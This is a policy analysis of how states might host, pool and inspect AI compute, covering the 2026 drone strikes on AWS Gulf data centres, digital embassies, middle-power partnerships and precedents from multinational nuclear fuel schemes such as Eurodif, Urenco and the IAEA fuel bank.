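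### The attacks of March 2026

The Brookings paper opens by describing an Iranian drone attack that damaged three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company.

Kahn (2026) wrote that Iranian drones or missiles had struck all three AWS sites. AWS specified, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that drones had directly hit two facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged the one in Bahrain. The buildings lost power, water from firefighting got into some of them, and banking and payment services failed. The sites were commercial cloud facilities, not the large AI campuses that American companies plan to build in the region.

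Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not this was the real reason, the claim suggests that a government renting part of a data centre could be attacked because of its host's alliances or another tenant's customers.

The damage lasted much longer than the first outage. AWS divides its cloud regions into availability zones, each containing one or more data centres. In September it announced it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with several zones damaged, so the damage there was either worse than AWS first reported or had grown since. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on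 AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes the loss of customer data in both countries as permanent.

Most customers had already resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy. This supports Estonia's approach, because a second copy in another country let them recover. It is much less reassuring for AI compute, because Arland could keep a copy of its models at home for the price of a few hard drives, but a second set of 20,000 chips would double the cost of its programme.

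AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has not said when full service will return. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Brookings also lists air defences and drone jammers, but warns that these are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. It adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data centre's physical safety.

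A site at home can be just as exposed as one abroad. Estonia sent its records abroad because it feared an attack on its own systems, and it chose a host far from its border with Russia. For a country in that position, it makes sense to compare having one site with having two, and a digital embassy in a peaceful country may be the safest place for the second.

### How immunity could block inspection

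The clauses that keep Belmark's police out could also keep out arms-control inspectors. If Belmark joined an agreement like MIRI's draft and promised to open every large data centre on its territory to inspectors, it could not keep that promise for Arland's site, because it would already have promised Arland never to enter. Arland might also have a right to send encrypted traffic that nobody could examine. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could find such a site useful.

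Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg allows inspection only with Estonia's consent. Article 3 bars Luxembourg's officials from entering without approval but leaves Estonia free to invite anyone. If Estonia refused, Luxembourg would have no legal way to let inspectors in. The treaty also bans improper use, but Luxembourg cannot look inside to check without Estonia's approval.

Arland and Belmark could solve most of this by writing inspection into the treaty that created the embassy. Arland would consent in advance to visits by named international inspectors for a stated purpose, such as counting chips or looking for signs of a prohibited training run. Belmark's police and courts would still have no right to enter. Estonia's treaty already presumes consent in an emergency. A new treaty could similarly presume consent to an inspection after, say, 48 hours' notice.

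Belmark could gather some of the evidence outside the immune area. Its customs officers could record every chip before it went in, and the electricity meter would give a rough idea of how many were running. At the rate of power use at Amazon's New Carlisle site, 20,000 H100s would draw about 31 megawatts. If the meter showed 60, Arland would need to explain the difference. The meter could not distinguish permitted from forbidden work, so inspectors would also need evidence about the computing itself. Arland could keep sealed records and let a mutually verified data centre test a sample, as the Oxford researchers propose, without giving Belmark its models or its citizens' data.

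Plans for digital embassies already include some oversight. The Saudi draft would require a register of all hubs and assign an authority to monitor compliance. The World Economic Forum's framework calls for independent audits and, where appropriate, AI safety evaluations. These checks would mainly serve the host and the guest, so an international agreement would have to give outside inspectors access to the results or let them do their own checks.

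The treaty would also have to settle what happens if Arland refuses an inspection. Letting Belmark's police break in would destroy the immunity that persuaded Arland to put its computing there. A better penalty might be to stop deliveries of new chips at once, then reduce the site's electricity in stages if Arland still refuses. An independent panel would have to authorise each step, because otherwise Belmark could use a false accusation to pressure Arland.

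Belmark would have the most leverage before it signed a hosting agreement. It could refuse to host any guest that did not accept inspectors, which would extend the rules to guests that had never joined the wider agreement. This would work only if other hosts did the same, because a country that wanted to avoid inspection could otherwise take its chips to a host that did not require it.

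## Proposals for middle powers to pool compute

Several recent proposals recommend that middle powers share chips with one another to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. Middle powers are states such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have significant AI resources but are far behind the United States and China. Each would give up some control over its own compute in return for a share in AI models that neither the United States nor China could withdraw.

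### The case for training together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of middle powers could train models that compete with the leading American and Chinese ones. The lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at Oxford University's AI governance initiative. The other 28 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for computer science, and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

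Proponents of pooling compute think a middle power that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access to it or have its data copied, while one that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily.

The case for pooling compute depends on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. A companion article on the OECD's AI site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running a model to printing copies.

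Suppose Arland and four other countries each have 20,000 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, Arland would need about 290 days to match the computing used to train Grok 4. All 100,000 chips working together would take 58 days, and the five countries would pay for one model instead of five.

### What the blueprint's figures show

Abecassis and colleagues say the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Their chart shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. These numbers come from a public list of clusters that misses most of the world's chips.

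By fuller estimates, the AI compute that non-American operators have outside the United States and China is roughly 8% of the world total. At the end of 2025 that was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, as many as Google DeepMind alone used. Middle powers therefore have enough chips between them to train a leading model, but most of the chips belong to companies with other customers.

Governments could more easily commit the public share of the EU's gigafactories. The blueprint assumed five of these by 2027, with more than 100,000 chips each. The seven now planned would open with a combined 220,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps not until 2028. Together, they could repeat the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model, in 26 days. If public authorities had a third of the computing time, the same run would take them 11 weeks.

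Staying near the front would cost much more than training one model. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. The training figures exclude salaries, and a developer also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts. The training figures may also be too low, since the blueprint projects $1.15 billion for 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up will probably require significantly more investment.

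They are more confident about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. They took the top 100 researchers listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar and counted anyone who came from or worked in such a country, so a French researcher who had spent twenty years in California would be included. The figure shows how many people a partnership might try to "call home", but not how many would leave their present jobs.

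### Different designs for a partnership

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a research institution for trustworthy AI that would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Programme directors would fund outside researchers, and in-house teams would handle work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. The institution would be a joint undertaking, a legal form the EU already uses for EuroHPC.

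Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also used the phrase "CERN for AI" when she announced the gigafactories. But the gigafactories will sell computing time to many customers, whereas the Centre for Future Generations wants an institution with its own research programme.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", under which countries would pool only what needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. It favours AI for factories, hospitals and power grids over another general chatbot. Japan could start with Noetra, a robotics AI project with 44 investors.

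Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a US-led coalition of democracies. They argue that limited grid capacity and local opposition will prevent the United States from building all the data centres it needs at home. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Members could speed up approval of each other's investments and might get better access to chips.

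| Proposal | Members | What they would share | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Computing, researchers and data for training | Member states, through appointed managers |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA states, with partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland | A research institution | Member countries |
| Brookings | Europe, Japan and South Korea at first | Large training runs, computing sites, testing and some data | Members, by supermajority on major allocations |
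| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | The United States and other democracies | Investment rules, supply chains and safety research | Companies and their own governments |

The Carnegie coalition would spread data centres among friendly countries without guaranteeing any of them computing time. It would also tie members more closely to American technology, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider an advantage. They acknowledge that a host country can tax and inspect its data centres but does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there. A government that mainly feared the US government would gain little independence from joining.

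### Who would host the chips

Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, so that enough researchers work in the same place. As far as possible, they would avoid chips that are in non-member countries or under foreign ownership, although the partnership could start by renting some. The founding members would have to choose the facilities' hosts.

The countries best able to pay for shared data centres may be poor places to build them. In the Carnegie model of ten countries, Finland and Canada rank close behind the United Arab Emirates and the United States as locations for a data centre, while Germany ranks last. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. A partnership that wants to build quickly might therefore ask German taxpayers to pay for chips installed in Finland.

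Brookings doubts that Europeans would easily agree to pool compute. Member states already compete over where compute will go, who will pay, whose data they will share and who will get the jobs. Giving every government a site would ease the argument but lose much of the benefit of pooling.

Linking existing sites might avoid some of this conflict. GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, which lets separate centres train one model. Each centre trains a copy on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model. The centres combine the changes and repeat this, so each centre's data never leave its country.

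Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated chips to keep only a marginal advantage over distributed ones. If they are right, members could pool their compute without moving their chips to one site. But a leading model is far larger than most models that researchers have trained across separate data centres, and the centres would have to exchange enormous updates without leaving their chips idle.

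### Keeping access if the host changes its mind

Members of a partnership that trains models can copy the model's weights during training and store them at home, a protection against the host that a partnership running a public service lacks. If Belmark seized the shared site in the seventh week of an eight-week run, Arland could continue from the last copy, provided it had chips elsewhere. If the 100,000 chips were split equally among five sites and the members lost one site, the full 58-day run would take about 72 days on the remaining chips.

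Every copy of the weights makes theft easier, however, because a spy can target the least secure country. The partnership could instead keep the weights in one place and let members use the model over the internet, but then the host could cut them off. The blueprint lets the founding members choose either approach or release the models to everyone.

Brookings suggests that countries should receive access in proportion to what they contribute, whether money, energy, data or technology. A supermajority would have to approve major allocations, so that no member could dominate or block the others. Countries could pursue their own projects but could not divert shared assets. These rules would help settle ordinary disputes but would not stop a host from sending police to the site. A host that did so would lose its share of later models and of the members' public contracts, which might deter it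 if the partnership was successful.

The members would also all depend on American chips. Noetra, for example, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Brookings expects Washington might attach conditions to chip licences or use security relationships to discourage countries from joining. It recommends joint stockpiles of chips, and software that can run on different suppliers' hardware. A stockpile would help for a while, but its chips would quickly become outdated.

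### Switzerland outside the European projects

Switzerland hosts CERN, whose founders put it there to make it neutral and open to many countries, but a European "CERN for AI" could leave Switzerland out. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, from early 2025, reports a European Commission spokeswoman as saying that such a project would normally be for EU countries and that the comparison with CERN is symbolic. The Swiss communications ministry said it had held no concrete talks about joining or hosting the project.

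The gigafactory rules later confirmed that Switzerland cannot host a site. Its researchers may still get some of the computing time because they rejoined Horizon Europe in 2025. Switzerland also has a share in the European supercomputer LUMI.

For Switzerland, being outside the EU is a bigger obstacle to joining EU compute projects than being neutral. Austria and Ireland are also militarily neutral, but they can host a gigafactory because they are EU members. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that Switzerland's access would depend on its political relations with the EU. Rizzoli's worst case was that the EU would treat AI like cybersecurity and exclude non-members from strategic projects.

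The United States also capped Switzerland's chip imports under the Diffusion Framework. A Tufts University academic suggested in an interview that the reason was Switzerland's neutrality and its being outside NATO, which made it seem that it might be as friendly to China as to the United States. That explanation can account for only part of the policy, because Ireland is also neutral and outside NATO but could buy freely, while Poland is in NATO and faced a cap.

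Both cases show that neutrality does not automatically entitle a host to anyone's chips. Switzerland cannot supply its own either. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, told Swissinfo that control of the whole supply chain was "completely impossible" for such a small country.

### ICAIN, Switzerland's computing network

Switzerland has also tried to share the compute it already has. In January 2024, ETH Zurich (2024) announced the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which would give researchers, especially in poorer countries, access to supercomputers, data and expertise. The founding members were:

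- the Swiss foreign ministry;
- the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL;
- the Swiss National Computing Centre, which runs the Alps supercomputer;
- CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI;
- ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers;
- Data Science Africa, an organisation of data scientists across the continent.

Researchers apply to ICAIN with a project and may use only resources they could not get elsewhere. They must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. The first pilot, with Data Science Africa, aimed to help farmers cope with climate change. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ICAIN is also working with AI Singapore to adapt a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia.

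ICAIN's achievements are harder to determine. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI*, a report on a conference session, describes Swiss work on weather prediction, plant disease, medicine and humanitarian law, but does not make clear which projects used ICAIN's computing time. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives no total for the hours shared, so it is unclear whether ICAIN has given its partners a substantial part of Alps or a token amount.

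In 2024, ICAIN's founders emphasised access for people who could not afford supercomputers. The department now promotes "sovereign" AI that governments can run on their own terms. But a project grant gives a government less security than a guaranteed share of a machine, because the Swiss and Finnish centres still control the chips and researchers have to apply again when their projects end.

### Agreements in 2026

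Governments continued to discuss shared compute in 2026 but mostly did not commit any. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent in Munich on 14 February and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), they will work together on expanding secure computing infrastructure, research and training. The announcement does not mention a joint site or any obligation to share computing hours.

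Indian and Swiss officials met in Bengaluru in early December to prepare for the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. They identified access to computing infrastructure as a possible area of cooperation, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026). An exchange might suit both countries, since India has many engineers and large datasets and Switzerland has the Alps supercomputer. They have only held talks so far.

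The agreement among 18 EU countries to buy gigafactory time together is much firmer because it has a budget and a legal body to manage the contracts. Companies are also forming alliances. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) presents a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI. France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a data centre venture worth more than $30 billion, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Such joint investment can pay for chips without giving either government a right to use them.

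### Doubts about cost and speed

Sceptics question whether middle powers should try to train leading models. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that countries such as Britain and Canada will not win the race for larger models and should cooperate on putting AI to use. It also argues that, for most purposes, wide use matters at least as much as a slightly more powerful model.

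The spending figures support this view. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a three-year budget of about $35–41 billion at the exchange rate Brookings uses. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Centre's proposed budget in about three weeks. Brookings estimates that even its narrower plan for industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while Europe's most plausible funding sources could provide tens of billions.

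Cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case further, because companies can download and adapt models that are nearly as good as the best American ones. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can restrict such models and that security agencies may stop developers from releasing the most powerful ones. A middle power could keep a model it had already downloaded, but it would fall behind if the releases stopped.

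Supporters of pooling also point out that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the leaders while spending much less. This supports pooling less than it seems to, because if clever methods make training cheap, South Korea may manage without partners, and if success depends on scale, even the combined public programmes may be too small. Pooling makes the most difference when one middle power can't afford to build a good model alone but ten could afford it together.

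A partnership's speed would depend as much on its organisation as on its funding. Brookings contrasts Airbus, a European aircraft maker with its own capital and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilots without producing a competitor to the American companies. An AI partnership that needed a vote for every purchase would probably resemble Gaia-X. The blueprint proposes letting appointed managers make most decisions, but governments that have paid billions may be reluctant to stay out of them.

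Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that missed its main goal would leave its members with trained researchers, better data and useful data centres. That is a sensible reason to start with a modest joint project, but it would not justify spending as much as the largest American companies do.

### Pooling among friends and agreements with rivals

A partnership that concentrated its training chips in a few sites would make a wider agreement easier to verify. Members would already have rules for recording who used the chips, and outsiders could check those records. Members could also negotiate as a group, which Abecassis and colleagues think would stop the United States and China from setting the rules alone.

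If middle powers pooled their compute and trained competitive models, they would become another leading developer, and the United States and China could not safely make a deal that left them out. Members of the partnership would want a full vote rather than the observer status that Plan A offers most countries. Under the ban on large training runs that MIRI proposes, the partnership would also have to give up its main purpose.

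Methods that let friendly countries train models together could also make cheating easier. Hidden chips scattered across many sites are a limited danger only while slow connections hold back training. If researchers found a way to train leading models across distant sites with little loss of speed, Arland could join a partnership without moving its chips, but a government breaking an agreement could also use many small sites instead of one that satellites could see.

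Membership rules may matter as much as the technology. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, so China would have reason to see their coalition as a rival. Competition for members has already begun. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, also cited by Brookings, which says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

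Kazakhstan has joined both groups. If the United States enforced the draft's terms, Kazakhstan might have to leave one, and other countries with ties to both powers would find it harder to host a site that both could use. A partnership of middle powers could keep such a site possible by letting members work with either power and by agreeing from the start to admit inspectors from both.

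## Shared nuclear fuel plants as an earlier attempt

Since 1946, diplomats have repeatedly asked states to rely on shared or foreign plants for nuclear fuel instead of building their own. Most countries with reactors buy their fuel abroad, but very few have promised never to make it. States objected for reasons much like those behind today's national AI programmes: fear of being cut off, national pride, hopes for new industries and resentment of rules that favoured the countries already ahead.

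### Why enrichment worries other governments

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest.

Most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 3.5% uranium-235 and weapons need about 93%, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. According to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency, uranium at 3.5% has already had six-tenths of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon. At 20%, the level some research reactors use, it has had nine-tenths. A large conference room could hold enough centrifuges to make material for a bomb, and an existing plant might make it in only a few months.

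### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mining and enrichment. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give up its bombs once the system was working. Under the proposal, no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

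The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto, and it considered international ownership and inspection an intrusion into its economy. The commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Much of the dispute was about who had to act first. Under Baruch's timetable, other countries would have accepted international control while the United States still had its weapons. A state that had to move its chips abroad before its rivals admitted inspectors would have a similar complaint.

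### The right that states read into Article IV

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left nuclear plants under national control. In return for the treaty's limits on states without nuclear weapons, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The article does not mention enrichment, and American officials have argued that it gives no specific right to enrich uranium. Iran and many other countries think it does. The experts of 2005 largely supported the second view, finding that the article's wording and negotiating history protect each country's choice of how to make its fuel, as long as the country does not seek weapons. A rule that only multinational plants could enrich uranium would therefore change the treaty's basic bargain.

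Many states without nuclear weapons opposed such a change. They complained that the nuclear powers had not made enough progress on disarmament or shared civilian technology as promised, and they saw new limits as further discrimination. India similarly objected to the treaty's two classes of members. The experts thought these states would accept a binding rule only if it applied to everyone, and only after further disarmament.

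Voluntary schemes had not done much better. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the IAEA studied regional fuel centres, an international plutonium store and guarantees of supply. The technical findings were mostly favourable, but the talks collapsed, mainly because governments could not agree on what a state had to promise in order to join. Some also feared that suppliers would interrupt deliveries. Reactor construction then slowed in much of the developed world, and the problem seemed less urgent.

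### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif, founded in 1973, put one enrichment plant in France and sold the output to partners in Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. France ran the plant and kept the technology to itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40% of a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif. This gave Iran a 10% share of Eurodif and a right to 10% of the uranium. Iran also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant and paid $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

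The government that took power in the 1979 revolution had little interest in nuclear energy. That June it announced it would abandon the programme and stop acquiring enriched uranium, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of France's Court of Cassation. Eurodif demanded compensation, and French courts froze the money that France owed Iran on the loan. A state's funds are normally immune from such orders, but the court held that Iran could not claim immunity because the loan had financed a commercial project.

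The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran recovered $1.6 billion, including interest. By then it wanted nuclear power again and asked for its uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Arms Control Today notes that Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, which cites the refusal as proof that it cannot trust foreign suppliers.

That account leaves out Iran's own cancellation in 1979. Still, part-ownership gave Iran very little protection, because the plant, the technology and the courts were all French. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg addresses one of these problems, the host country's courts, by making Estonia's servers immune from legal process. A country that paid in advance for computing abroad would need similar protection for its money.

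The European partners fared better. Eurodif gave them a secure supply, although Italy had to pay for uranium it could not use after its nuclear programme slowed.

### Iran's terms for a shared plant

The location of enrichment was still an obstacle in 2025. That May, the United States adopted an Omani idea for a regional consortium to enrich uranium under international monitoring, but wanted the plants outside Iran (Axios, *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*, 2025). A senior Iranian official replied that a consortium inside Iran might "warrant consideration", while one elsewhere was "certainly doomed to fail" (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, then said that giving up enrichment was "100 per cent" against the country's interests (The Irish Times, *Khamenei dismisses US nuclear proposal and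 says Iran will keep enriching uranium*, 2025).

Senior American officials said Iran had also turned down a permanent supply of free nuclear fuel, according to NewKerala's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Plan* (2026). These talks ended in war on 28 February 2026. In November Iran sent a new nuclear proposal, which the United States was reviewing, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

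Iran was therefore willing to discuss sharing a plant but not moving one abroad. But its position is a poor guide to what other countries would accept, because a government that wanted the option of building a bomb would also insist on having the plant at home.

### Why Urenco lasted

In the early 1970s, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco, which still enriches uranium. Each country could have developed centrifuges alone, but not at a competitive cost, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate. Politics also mattered, because a plant in Germany was so sensitive at the time that the first German-owned capacity went to the Netherlands, where an international team ran it.

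Unlike Eurodif, Urenco had plants in all three countries, so no partner depended on a single host. A committee of the three governments decides on safeguards, customers and technology transfers, while managers run the business. The IAEA experts considered this separation one of the company's strengths.

The partnership still nearly broke up. The members had planned to use one centrifuge design, but in 1974 they let each country continue with its own. They had also agreed to own every plant equally, but later changed the shares until the home country owned 90%. Urenco reunited its operations only in 1993. It then concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A country that left could keep running its existing plant but would struggle to build new centrifuges. Partners in a computing project could try to create a similar dependence,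 for example by dividing responsibility for chips, software and power.

Urenco also failed to protect its centrifuge designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch firm working on the centrifuges, took designs to Pakistan for its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### The 2005 report and the fuel bank

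Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked the expert group in 2004 how to limit the spread of enrichment without leaving countries short of fuel. The group considered supply guarantees, converting national plants to multinational ownership, and building new joint plants. It recommended voluntary participation because states were unlikely to agree to a binding rule soon. Its members disagreed on whether multinational plants were desirable or even feasible.

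Their report lists several peaceful reasons to build a national plant: independence from foreign suppliers, bad experiences with them, prestige, industrial benefits and the hope of producing fuel more cheaply. The experts thought a guarantee of supply could address the first two, but that countries seeking prestige or new industries would need other incentives. The market already supplied most buyers well. One Finnish nuclear plant had bought enrichment from three companies in two years, and world capacity exceeded demand by about 30%.

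The most concrete result of this debate is a fuel bank in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, offered $50 million for a reserve so that countries would feel less need for enrichment plants, on the condition that governments provide another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and it opened in October 2019.

The IAEA owns the reserve, which holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is enough for one full load of a large reactor or three regular refuellings, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Donors initially pledged $150 million to cover set-up and estimated running costs until 2036. A country can buy from the reserve only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. It must also have a full inspection agreement and no unresolved inspection issues before the IAEA's board.

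No country has asked for any of the uranium, according to the operator's statement in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. VOA pointed out before the bank opened that the best outcome is that nobody ever needs it, so the lack of requests does not make it a failure. But there is little evidence that the bank has persuaded a country not to enrich. The United Arab Emirates, one of its donors, promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich uranium, a year before the IAEA approved the bank. Countries do not have to make this promise to use the bank.

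### Belfield's chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet international safeguards. A new AI agency would write the safeguards and monitor compliance. Countries would get chips in return for regulating large training runs and, eventually, admitting inspectors.

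The exporting countries would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record it in a registry. They would then track changes of owner, audit suppliers at random and require security features such as location checks. They would withhold chips from states outside the safeguards only after taking these steps.

Buyers could keep the chips on their own territory, so the scheme involves inspecting chips in place rather than pooling them. A national programme could still build at home, but the scheme would let the exporting countries decide whether that programme could expand.

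Belfield recognises that the agreement could seem as unfair as the treaty, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. The hostile reaction to the American Diffusion Framework a few months later supports that concern. Belfield also thinks the agency would be more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. In that case, it would have no inspectors in China, which has the second-largest stock of AI compute.

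### What makes compute easier to pool

Chip production is unusually concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agreement on chip supply would need active help from only a few states, which Belfield identifies as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These states could direct new chips to a shared site and, if a member seized the site, stop that member from buying more.

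Withholding replacement chips would hurt a country quickly because chips lose value within a few years. If the world's AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, a country with no new chips would lose more than four-fifths of its share in two years. A working enrichment plant, by contrast, can produce useful fuel for decades. The pressure would be weaker if an agreement stopped everyone from expanding, because a country's old chips would then keep most of their relative value.

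Members can also use compute from a distance. A data centre can return an answer abroad in seconds, whereas the first French shipment to the Kazakh fuel bank took more than four weeks by road, sea and rail. A shared data centre can keep the chips and the model and send members the results, while a shared fuel plant has to send them uranium that is already part of the way to weapons grade.

Small national computing sites may also be less dangerous than small enrichment plants, because a room of centrifuges can produce material for a bomb while a room of chips cannot train a leading model. Countries could therefore keep smaller machines at home and pool only their largest training runs, as Brookings recommends for middle powers.

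### What makes compute harder to pool

Nuclear fuel is much easier to store than computing time. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, and its owner can keep more in a warehouse. Computing time is lost if nobody uses it. If a foreign host cut the connection, everyday AI services would stop at once, and members would have only their stored copies of the models.

A compute version of the fuel bank would also be expensive. Uranium can stay in its cylinders for years, though the IAEA must periodically recertify them. Reserve chips would need regular replacement, and leaving them idle would be hard to justify during a shortage. The operator could rent them out until an emergency, but would have to remove customers when a member needed the chips.

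The small number of chipmakers puts a shared data centre at a disadvantage. If one supplier refuses them, nuclear fuel buyers can turn to companies in several countries, including Russia, whereas the data centre's members would have few alternatives to American chips.

Misuse of AI chips is also harder to recognise. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can test tiny particles for uranium enriched beyond the declared level. AI chips can switch from running a translation service to training a forbidden model without leaving a comparable physical trace, so partners at a shared site would have to rely on records of the computing.

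Pooling the technology could also make theft more damaging. Khan's designs were useful only to a country that could build and run thousands of centrifuges, but someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Keeping the model at one site would reduce this risk but leave members with the problem Iran had at Eurodif, where owning a share of the plant did not guarantee any of its output.
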